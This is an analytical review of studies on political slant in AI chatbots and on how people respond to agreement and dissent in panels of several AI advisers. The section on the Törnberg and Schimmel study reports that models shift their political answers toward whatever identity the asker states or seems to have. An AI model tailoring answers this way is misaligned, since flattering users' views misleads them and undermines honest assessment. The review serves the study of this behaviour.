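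In Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, which covers models released by late summer 2025, even Democrats saw a left slant in three of five major models, and Grok ranked furthest left. Hall acknowledges that readers can mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. But Democrats had little partisan reason to complain of a left slant, so their agreement with Republicans makes the finding more credible.

The Post counted arguments instead of asking readers for their impressions. It queried six models with no personalisation and a strict limit of 30 words per answer, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. An answer was one-sided if it contained only left-leaning or only right-leaning arguments, and balanced if it contained both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that argued only for the left:

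| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab, a right-wing platform) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok gave more answers with only right-leaning arguments than any other model did, but it gave even more with only left-leaning arguments.

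In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the study behind the Chalmers announcement, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked models to write texts instead of answering questions. They took 97 policy propositions from three Swedish websites that match voters with parties, added ten of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief, a tweet or a letter to the editor. Each prompt had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea, which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total.

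Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each text on a five-step scale from exclusively for the proposition to exclusively against it, or marked it as a refusal. The middle grade covered texts that were balanced, descriptive or unclear. The researchers converted the grades to numbers from +2 (for) to −2 (against) and averaged them for each model and proposition, using only the neutral prompts. For example, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour of a third legal gender, 25 in the middle and 37 against, and refused three times. Its average was −0.46, although a third of its texts were in the middle. The researchers have not finished checking the grades against human coders' grades.

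The researchers also measured the average distance between each model's positions and those of the eight parties in the Swedish parliament. The Social Democrats, the largest party, were closest to all six models, though for Grok they were practically tied with the Moderates, who lead the right-wing bloc. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In Chalmers University of Technology's announcement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma interprets the results as a tendency to land near the centre of Swedish politics, not as support for any party.

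### Why the two tests disagree

Both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, so the choice of models is not the main reason for the difference. DeepSeek argued exclusively for the left 70% of the time in the Post's test, but showed no statistically distinguishable preference for any party in the Swedish study. The contrast is even clearer for OpenAI's models, though the two tests may have used different versions. GPT-5.5 gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test, while the GPT model in the Swedish study wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of 107 issues, far more than any other model.

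Length probably explains part of this. A 30-word answer on whether to keep the death penalty has barely enough room for one reason on each side, while an essay has plenty. Gemini gave both sides within the limit, so the limit doesn't force models to take one side, but it does penalise those that would have added the other side in a third sentence. People who ask a chatbot about politics usually set no word limit.

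The tests also used different standards for left and right. The Post sorted arguments by the US political spectrum, where GPT-5.5's support for single-payer healthcare is a left-wing position. Bruinsma and colleagues note that Sweden is generally further left on taxes and welfare. A model could therefore give the same answers in both countries and look left-wing in the United States but centrist in Sweden.

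The Swedish prompts also seem to have encouraged agreement. Neutral prompts contained the proposition, as in "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro". No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 propositions. The table gives the average positions of Grok and the other five models on some of the issues where they differed most.

| Proposition | Other five models | Grok |
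|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | −0.03 | +1.22 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | +0.83 | −0.46 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +0.79 | +1.92 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +0.68 | +1.55 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +0.63 | +1.40 |

The other five models supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the law on gender recognition, positions that point in opposite political directions. Models that tend to support whatever proposition they receive will side with the left on some issues and the right on others, and will average out near the middle. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that support for a proposition as written is not a left-right position. Grok's pattern is harder to explain by a tendency to agree, because it supported the conservative side in all five rows, including the one where this meant opposing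 the proposition.

The measure of distance also can't distinguish a model with centrist views from one that avoids taking a side or one that agrees with everybody. Parties could score −2, −1, +1 or +2 on an issue but never zero, while a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score zero on every issue. That model would come out closest to the party that most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over "completely agree" or "completely disagree". Its distance from each party would lie between 1 and 2, as do all the distances in the study, which run from 1.45 to 1.92.

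The Swedish study therefore gives good evidence that Grok differs from the other models on migration, crime and gender, and weaker evidence that the others are centrist. The Post's test shows the arguments several models produce in brief answers to American questions. A Danish test gives some support to both sets of results. According to a 2026 news release from the University of Copenhagen, models scored in the centre or to the left of it on a questionnaire from the 2022 Danish election, but all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

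### Answers that depend on the asker

Most earlier research gave models a political questionnaire, often the Political Compass Test, and placed the answers on a scale. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) objects that the Political Compass is not a scientifically valid survey instrument and that small changes to the prompt change the findings. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* argues that no method reliably elicits a model's "opinions". Questionnaires also make the model choose from fixed options, which it doesn't have to do when a citizen asks it to explain a tax proposal.

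Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much models' answers depend on who seems to be asking. They gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to 14–43%, and all six models were closer to Republicans on most questions. The same sentence with "progressive Democrat" raised the share to 85–93%.

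The researchers also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When that person stated no identity, 75% of the models' guesses were the option that Democrats prefer. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that questionnaires partly measure how models accommodate an imagined academic. They accept that a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican" may also act as an instruction to answer like one, and that this probably explains some of the shift, but under either explanation the left-wing score is not a fixed property of the model.

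This matters for multi-model displays because many chatbots can draw on earlier conversations, which the Post and Chalmers tests both left out. If a user's history affects answers the way the sentence in the experiment did, a conservative and a progressive could ask the same models about the same law and each see the models agree, but on opposite answers that partly reflect the user's own opinion. A designer could prevent this by sending the question to every model without the user's profile or previous messages.

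### The developers' own tests

Developers usually measure whether a model treats both political sides equally. This does not show which side the model takes when a user has not chosen one. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topics from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two replies in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

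A model can score well on Anthropic's test and still lean politically. If it writes equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, it is even-handed by Anthropic's definition, even if it argues for abolition whenever someone asks what the country should do. The Swedish study shows how easily models follow a requested direction. When the prompt called a proposal a bad idea, all six models wrote opposing texts at least 97% of the time. Anthropic also counted how often replies acknowledged the opposing view, which is closer to what the Post measured. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46%. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing views substantially more often than Opus 4.7, but in the Post's test Opus 4.8 still gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time.

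OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and opinions presented as the model's own. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The second figure is a weak measure of bias in political answers, because the total also includes responses such as recipes, emails and code.

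Hall criticises both companies for using their own models as judges. A grader that shares a model's leaning may miss it, and Hall's team found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of American readers. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But if the two models share a leaning, their agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are fair. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one reply sounded neutral but failed to do what the user had asked.

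### False consensus in a panel

*False consensus* is agreement among models that reflects shared training or leanings rather than independent support for a conclusion. The Post's figures show how often it could appear. GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments on 80% of the questions and DeepSeek did so on 70%, so a display with these two models would show both giving only left-wing arguments on at least half of the questions, and possibly on as many as 70%. A user might find this agreement convincing because one model is American and the other Chinese.

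A larger panel would not necessarily help. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), the source of the writing tasks in the Swedish study, tested eight models from four families on 212 political issues. It compared how often each pair of models wrote for, against or neutrally on each issue, on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (completely different). The largest average difference between any two models was 0.02. On 17 of the 20 issues with data on American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. These models date from 2024. The newer ones in the Swedish study were less alike, but the positions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral still followed each other closely across issues.

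If the designer added Gemini 3.1 Pro to the panel of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, the user would see two left-wing answers and one answer with both sides on at least 43% of the Post's questions. This improves on the smaller panel, which showed only the two left-wing answers, because the user also reads an argument for the other view. For example, when the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour. But Gemini never argued only for the right, so the display would still include no answer that takes that side.

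Adding Grok also changes the display on a third legal gender. The other five Swedish models would lean in favour, and Grok would make the panel five to one. Of the eight parties in parliament, three supported the proposal and five opposed it, including the Social Democrats and the Moderates. A reader of the six-model display might wrongly think that only an eccentric minority opposes a third legal gender. By the previous section's definition of visible dissent, a single opposing model would not count as a split.

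Grok can't represent conservatives in general, either. In the Post's test, it took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights but argued only for the left on 40% of the questions. The Decoder suspects that someone at xAI deliberately changed the model's answers on certain topics, since its position on trans rights matches Musk's. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, also points to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. If they are right, where users of such a panel see disagreement depends partly on what one company's owner cares about. The panel might show disagreement on trans rights but none on taxes or healthcare.

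A panel of models is not a sample of voters, parties, experts or any other group a citizen would recognise. Choosing models to produce an even split would make the count no less arbitrary. On questions of value, a better display might show party positions or a poll of voters beside the models' answers. The Swedish voting advice sites already publish the party positions this would require.

A designer could also tell each model to be neutral. In the Dartmouth and Stanford study, this instruction led readers to see less slant and rate the answers as better. In Hall's later results, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. The instruction would bring the arguments for both sides into every answer, but it would make the models more alike, so comparing them would show less. It could also create a false balance on questions where the evidence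 clearly favours one side.

### Shared leaning or shared evidence

Models might agree with one side because that side is right. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a model that rejects them may be following the evidence or a widely held principle. Röttger and colleagues mention earlier research in which models trained to be truthful leaned further left. They also suggest that a model may support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support it. Their results can't show why models agree with one side.

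In *IssueBench*, the models clearly opposed the death penalty (around −0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1), while Democratic voters were almost evenly divided (−0.04). This makes it unlikely that the models simply copy a party, but it doesn't show that evidence produced their position. Hall describes the death penalty as a question on which people may agree about the basic facts but disagree about which values matter most. Shared evidence could explain why models agree on whether executions deter murder, but it can't by itself explain why they agree that the state should never execute anyone.

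Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the evidence and checking whether the recommendation changes. They could ask each model whether a state should pass a voter identification law, assuming first that the law doesn't affect turnout and then that it lowers turnout by five percentage points. A model that reasons from evidence should become less favourable to the law in the second case. If it opposes the law equally strongly in both cases, its opposition must rest on something other than turnout. That may be a good reason, such as the cost of obtaining identification, but the display should then state it.

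Another test would use factual questions whose known answers please the left in half the cases and the right in the other half. If the questions are equally difficult, models that follow the evidence should make about as many mistakes on each half. If several models more often reject true claims that please the right than true claims that please the left, they share a leaning that affects their factual answers as well as their recommendations. The Post's questions can't be used for this test because many have no correct answer.

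A third test is whether models' answers change with the asker's identity, since evidence about a law doesn't change when a Republican asks about it. The shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel measured are therefore hard to explain by evidence alone. However, many of their questions concerned opinions, which a model might reasonably help a user express. Repeating their experiment with only factual questions would be more revealing. If the models' answers stopped shifting, their agreement on facts would deserve more trust than their agreement on policy, which would be a good reason to display the two separately.

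## Advice from one, three or five AIs

A voter who might dismiss one chatbot's disagreement may give in when three or five chatbots all disagree, either because so many advisers seem unlikely to be wrong or because it is uncomfortable to be the only one with a different view. Psychologists call these *informational* and *normative* influence. Both produce *conformity*, in which people change their judgements to match a group's. In Solomon Asch's 1950s study, described in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants heard everyone around them give the same wrong answer to an easy visual question and gave that answer too in 37% of trials. Researchers have since run similar experiments with AIs in place of the group.

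### Accuracy with one, three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave 260 of them advice from one, three or five AIs. (The other 88 took part in a follow-up.) Each participant made 50 predictions, all of the same kind. Some read profiles from a 1994 US census and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Others predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years, and the rest predicted whether speed daters would want to meet their partner again.

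Participants first gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AIs' answers one at a time, each with a short explanation, and had to pick out the features that each AI had highlighted. Finally, they answered again. This procedure ensured that they read all the advice, which users of a real display may not do.

The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that predict by applying a series of yes-or-no rules, all trained on cases from the same pool of 500. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test profiles, so every adviser was 70% accurate regardless of panel size. GPT-4o then turned the three features that mattered most to each prediction into a readable explanation. Real chatbots write their own arguments and differ in accuracy, which gives users more information to judge them by, but some of it could be misleading.

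Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, their final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, the median participant's final accuracy was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in either task, and panel size made no significant difference to accuracy in the reoffending task.

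These gains are small compared with what participants could have gained by following the advice. Copying a single adviser throughout would have given a score of 70%, higher than the typical participant in the dating task achieved even with three advisers to compare. A majority vote of three would have scored 78.4% if the advisers' errors had been independent, but they were trained on the same cases and probably shared errors.

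Larger panels did not make people significantly more willing to abandon their own answers, whether right or wrong. People responded much more strongly to how the advisers on a panel were split.

### Unanimous and divided panels

Panels of three either agreed or split two to one. The table covers only profiles where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's. It shows how often participants switched when the majority was right (relative AI reliance) and how often they kept their own answer when the majority was wrong (relative self-reliance).

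| Task | Switched to a right answer, unanimous panel | Switched to a right answer, 2–1 split | Kept a right answer, unanimous panel | Kept a right answer, 2–1 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, a dissenting adviser helped participants keep right answers but also made them less likely to correct wrong ones. Participants who began with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, but 60% of the time when one adviser agreed with them. Participants who began with the wrong answer corrected it 90% of the time when all three advisers were right, but only 46% of the time when one adviser was wrong.

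Discrimination, the gap between how much right and wrong advice people follow, therefore hardly changed. In the income task, participants followed 90% of right advice and 79% of wrong advice from unanimous panels, a gap of 11 percentage points. From split panels, they followed 46% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, a gap of 6 points. In the other two tasks, the gap was between −9 and +6 points. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they give little sign that a split helped anyone see when the majority was wrong. Splits mainly made people more reluctant to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong.

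The comparison is also limited because Tsuchiya and Baba let disagreements arise naturally from the trees' different rules, and the trees were more accurate when they agreed. Participants therefore had good reason to give unanimous advice more weight, and this sensible habit explains some of the right answers they gave up. The experiments in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* avoided this problem by holding accuracy equal.

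The habit still helped participants less than they could have expected. If three advisers with 70% accuracy and a participant with 64% accuracy all made their errors independently, a participant whom all three contradicted would be wrong about 88% of the time and should nearly always switch. Participants in the income task switched in 84% of such cases, but their final answers were right in only 57% of them.

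Unanimous advice was probably accurate overall because it covered many easy profiles, on which participants had already given the same answer as the AIs. It was much less reliable when it contradicted participants. A display might report how often a panel's unanimous answers have been right, but a voter who is about to change their mind needs to know how often the panel was right when people disagreed with it, which could be much lower.

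### One dissenter among five

Each question had only two answers, so when one adviser in a panel of five dissented, that adviser agreed with any participant who disagreed with the other four. Participants who had this support switched to the majority's answer less often. In the reoffending task, those who disagreed with the majority switched in 67% of cases when the panel was unanimous and in 38% when one adviser dissented. The share fell from 65% to 42% in the dating task and from 88% to 74% in the income task, though the difference in the income task was not statistically significant.

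There is weaker evidence that the dissenter led to better decisions. When most or all of the AIs were wrong, participants kept their right answers more often with a dissenter than under unanimity in the income task (51% vs. 20%) and the dating task (62% vs. 44%), but less often in the reoffending task (50% vs. 58%). None of these differences was significant. The standard deviations were as high as 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that many participants saw only one or two such cases.

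Accuracy rose in all three tasks after participants saw a four-to-one panel. But in the reoffending task, on profiles where participants first disagreed with the majority, their final answers were right 37% of the time when one AI dissented and 67% of the time when all five agreed. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views to encourage reflection. Their results support doing this to reduce conformity, but it may also make people less likely to follow a majority that is right.

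People may also find a unanimous panel more convincing than its number of votes justifies. A vote of four to one should be as convincing as three to none, because only the margin matters when advisers are independent and equally accurate. But participants switched less often for four to one in every task: 74% against 84% for income, 38% against 56% for reoffending and 42% against 63% for dating. This comparison is only suggestive, because different people saw the two kinds of panel and the paper does not test the difference. If the pattern holds, showing Grok as the only dissenter among six models could weaken users' trust in the majority by more than one vote justifies.

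When five advisers split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly in any task. When the majority was right, participants who had started with the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 22–31% of the time. Their confidence fell significantly in the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to hesitation and confusion.

A narrow majority also gives people less to learn from, since a three-to-two majority of independent advisers is no more reliable than a single adviser. But the same is true of a two-to-one majority, and participants who saw one became more accurate in all three tasks. This somewhat supports the confusion explanation, because people with five advisers had more reasons to reconcile. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest arranging the advisers' reasons so that users can easily compare them. For a question about voter turnout, a display could put the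 studies each model relied on side by side, which would help more than five separate essays.

In the follow-up, 88 people received advice from three AIs with photographs, names and a conversational style. Their accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the plain panel of three. Designers who want to limit conformity would probably achieve more by changing how they report agreement than by removing human-like features.

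### Second opinions on film reviews

Some displays might offer one main answer and add a second model's opinion. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this arrangement with American crowd workers, who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20. In the first experiment, with 428 people, three of the four groups also saw another worker's judgement of each review.

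Second opinions made people follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. Accuracy did not change significantly. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the reviews, the fall in overreliance raised accuracy by about 3 points, while the rise in underreliance lowered it by about 4.6.

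If both effects stayed the same size, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the main AI was right less than about two thirds of the time. Leading chatbots do better than that on many factual questions, so second opinions could easily make their users less accurate. Both effects would probably be smaller for models that seldom disagree, but Lu and colleagues also expect second opinions to do more harm the more accurate the AI is.

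Some of the second opinions were also poor. The published agreement rates imply that workers who usually agreed with the AI were right on about 72% of the reviews, and those who seldom agreed with it were right on about 42%, which is worse than guessing. Disagreement from either group significantly reduced reliance on the AI, but agreement did not increase it, contrary to the idea that users gain confidence when two sources match.

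In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues showed 516 people the same kinds of second opinion but told some of them that the opinions came from another AI. This label did not significantly affect reliance. The group most similar to users of a multi-model display saw a supposed second AI that usually agreed with the first. This group was significantly less accurate than people who saw no second opinion, and its overreliance was not significantly lower.

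The third experiment, with 336 people, showed a second opinion only to participants who clicked a button. Just over a third of those who had the button used it. The most encouraging result comes from 31 of them, whose second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI. Their overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without the button, and their underreliance was not significantly higher.

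This group is small and chose to ask, and underreliance still rose across everyone who had the button. Participants requested second opinions slightly more often when the AI was wrong, though this difference may be due to chance. If users have some sense of when an answer is doubtful, a "compare with other models" button would cause less needless doubt than a comparison under every answer.

### Panels with a single opinion

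Many political questions, unlike questions about income and film reviews, have no right answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 94 people discuss two social issues in a chat window with one, three or five AI agents. The issues were whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games contribute to violence among young people. All the agents in a conversation shared one view, which matched the participant's on one issue and opposed it on the other. The researchers used the same arguments in every group, so participants with more agents did not see more arguments.

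When the agents opposed the participants' views, participants who talked to three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked to one agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did. When the agents agreed with the participants, five agents made opinions more extreme by 0.58 points, significantly more than three agents did (0.13). One agent made them more extreme by 0.25 points, which did not differ significantly from the effect of three or five.

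Participants felt more pressure from larger groups. On a seven-point scale of pressure to agree, they averaged 3.8 with five agents and 3.1 with one when the topic was self-driving cars, and 3.7 with five agents and 2.9 with one when it was video games. In written answers, one participant (3%) in the one-agent group mentioned feeling pressure, compared with 12% in the three-agent group and 20% in the five-agent group.

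Some of this pressure came from how the host, an agent that ran the conversation, described the other agents. One participant briefly felt "like an outsider" when the host pointed out that Bella, Cody and Nathan all agreed. A participant in the five-agent group compared the agents to "a high school clique". A synthesiser that opens its summary with "all three models agree" announces agreement in much the same way. Putting the models' reasons first might reduce the pressure, although Song and colleagues did not test this.

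Song and colleagues attribute the weaker shift in the five-agent group to *reactance*, a tendency to resist persuasion that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. They report that more people in this group rejected the agents' arguments and moved further from the agents' position. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure reactance and had only about 30 people in each group. Participants' own accounts also count against it. The share who said that opposing agents had changed their opinion at least somewhat rose from 18% with one agent to 29% with three and 37% with five.

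Adding agents increased the pressure people felt to agree but did not make the agents' view seem more accurate. Similar shares of people found the opposing arguments convincing with one agent (32%), three (27%) and five (36%). Song and colleagues suggest that people may see several agents as one system repeating itself. If so, these participants avoided correlation neglect but still felt outnumbered.

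### Facts and opinions

Tsuchiya and Baba present their results as a counterexample because their participants did take agreement as a sign of correctness. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the results differ because accuracy mattered in their tasks, while Song and colleagues asked about social issues.

The difference between the two studies is less clear than that, however. Whether violent games contribute to violence is partly a question of fact, and this was the issue on which three agents shifted opinions significantly more than one agent did. The number of agents made no significant difference to opinions on self-driving cars, a topic that is more clearly a matter of policy.

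*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared the two types of question directly. In the study, 127 British and American participants discussed one factual statement and one question of value, such as a policy preference, with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. For one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. For another, one agent opposed the participant and two were supportive. For a third, the agents started with the same two-to-one split, but one supportive agent switched sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

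On factual statements, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and most, and a lone opponent changed them least. On questions of value, the differences between groups were smaller and less consistent, and opinions moved about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. People seem to rely more on how many AIs agree when they think there is a correct answer. This is reasonable if the AIs' errors are independent but risky otherwise.

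Lee and Lee interpret the small changes in the second group as consistent with the idea that a single dissenter reduces pressure to conform. Their experiment is a weak test of that idea because the dissenter opposed the participant, who had two agents on their side and so faced little pressure. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment is more relevant because the dissenter supported a participant whom everyone else contradicted.

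Tsuchiya and Baba also propose letting models debate before they answer, and the group whose agents changed sides shows a risk of this design. On factual statements, participants' confidence rose as the agents converged, and by the last round it exceeded that of people with a single opponent. Lee and Lee think that gradual convergence can feel like accumulating evidence even when no new information appears. Other participants became suspicious when an agent switched without explanation. A display that shows models changing their answers should therefore give the new evidence or argument behind each change.

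People do not necessarily resist AI advice on values, even if the number of advisers matters less there. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied 165 people who responded to 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. On 12 of the dilemmas, the advice went against the answers that people normally gave. One group heard it from six people on a video call, another from an AI that only stated its choice, and a third from an AI that added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. (The "AI" was a set of recordings.)

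On the researchers' index, where lower numbers mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the six people, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that didn't. Venerina and colleagues conclude that one AI giving reasons influenced people about as much as a unanimous human group.

None of these experiments used an issue that divides people by party, and Song and colleagues deliberately chose fairly neutral ones. Committed partisans may resist an opposing panel more strongly than these participants did and more readily accept one that agrees with them. The results still suggest displaying the two parts of a question about voter identification differently. The division among models is some evidence about whether the law lowers turnout, and users need to know how often such panels are wrong when people disagree with them. When the question is whether a state should pass the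 law, showing how many models take each side mainly adds pressure. The models' reasons would still persuade people if the count were left out, but a voter can examine a reason and decide that it is bad.

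## Disagreement that users saw and did not use

When the advisers in the panel experiments disagreed, people became less willing to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people saw a conflict but behaved much as if they hadn't. Nidhi Mishra and four colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published the experiment in November 2026. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that showing people the separate parts of an AI's assessment would help most when the parts disagreed. Instead, showing the parts changed people's behaviour only when the parts agreed.

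### Two assessments of a used car

The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had bought or evaluated used cars before, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each looked at 16 listings from the German site mobile.de and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers beforehand.

The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which assessed every car three times: once from the price and photographs, once from the price and specifications such as mileage, and once from all of this information. All participants saw the third, overall verdict, and half of them also saw the first two. In a political version, a chatbot might assess a voter identification law once from turnout statistics and once from interviews with voters, then show both assessments with its overall answer.

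Conflicts often arise on hard cases, where advice is also more likely to be wrong. If people follow conflicting advice less often in an ordinary test, they may be reacting to the display or to the difficulty of the case, and their caution may be justified. Mishra and colleagues therefore chose 32 car listings on which the two assessments agreed and 32 on which they conflicted, with the overall verdict right on exactly 24 of each. Whether the assessments agreed therefore gave no indication of whether the verdict was right. People with and without the extra assessments judged cars from the same pool, so any difference between the two groups, beyond chance, must come from the display.

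| Photo and specification assessments | What participants saw | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Overall verdict only | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | Overall verdict and both assessments | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Conflicted | Overall verdict only | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Conflicted | Overall verdict and both assessments | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When the assessments agreed, people who saw the assessments followed about seven more right verdicts and about three more wrong ones per 100 cars. Their accuracy on these cars rose by almost 4 percentage points, but they became no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The gap between the share of right verdicts they followed and the share of wrong verdicts they followed shrank from 8 points to 5. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, while the most successful group, which saw both assessments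 with written explanations, averaged 66.9%.

People rejected more wrong verdicts on cars with conflicting assessments, even when they couldn't see the conflict (46.2% against 37.5%). Something about the cars may have made people suspicious, but the evidence for this is weak because the pool contained only eight wrong verdicts of each kind.

The conflicts did not predict errors in this experiment, so ignoring them was not a mistake. Participants could not have known this, because nobody told them what a conflict meant and they never learned whether a decision had been correct. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked at the separate assessments on each car. Some may have considered a conflict and dismissed it, while others may never have noticed it.

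The layout may have made the conflicts look less serious as well. Only two answers were possible, so the overall verdict had to match one of the two conflicting assessments. Participants therefore saw two verdicts against one, which they could easily have mistaken for a majority. The photo assessment also tended to find prices reasonable, so its disagreement with the specifications may have seemed routine.

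The participants' real error was to be reassured by agreement. One model produced all three verdicts, using the same knowledge and assumptions to assess the photographs and the specifications. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the two assessments as independent confirmation, a form of correlation neglect, but the experiment can't show that this was the reason.

### Studies in which conflict changed behaviour

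Earlier experiments found that conflicting advice can reduce overreliance. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024), in *Dissenting Explanations*, had 178 people sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The advisers were two simple text classifiers, not chatbots. The main one was right on 87% of reviews overall and the other on 79%, but the experiment used only 20 reviews on which they disagreed. The main classifier was right on 12 of these and the other on 8.

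One group saw the main classifier's verdict with the words that supported it highlighted. A second group also saw another model's opposite prediction, with the words that supported that prediction highlighted. This second group followed significantly fewer of the main classifier's wrong verdicts, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

Reingold and colleagues argue correctly that accuracy would have fallen if people had only become warier of right verdicts. But it would have risen if they had only become warier of wrong ones, and it stayed stable. Someone who rejects two more wrong verdicts and ends up with the same score must also have rejected two more right ones.

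A comparison with 45 people who had no AI advice, and who were right 61% of the time, supports this reading. Their agreement with the main classifier was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Among people who saw the classifier's verdict with one explanation, it was 0.34. Reingold and colleagues report that agreement among those who also saw the dissent was similar to that of people with no AI. Participants who saw the dissent seem to have gone back to their own judgement, which did not make them less accurate because the classifier was right on only 60% of these reviews. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people who reacted the same way would lose a lot of accuracy.

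Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, studied conflicts between answers from one chatbot. Their 252 participants read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The researchers obtained the passages from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in September 2023 and then edited them. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

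Participants had first answered the question themselves. When the passages all contradicted a participant's answer, 54 of 57 people switched. When three passages split two to one and the majority contradicted the participant, 38 of 54 did. The split reduced switching by about as much when the majority was right as when it was wrong:

| Passages | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
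|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

These groups are small, but they show no sign that conflict helped people recognise a wrong majority.

Lee and colleagues also report that conflict improved comprehension, measured by three questions about the passages. One participant wrote that having different answers "made me think more about what the text was saying". The benefit appeared with two passages but not with three, where readers had more text to read and many went with the majority. It also depends on a statistical adjustment, because people with consistent and conflicting passages had similar raw scores. Every conflicting pair contained one right passage and one wrong one, so the adjustment can't fully separate the effect of conflict from the effect of mixing right and wrong passages.

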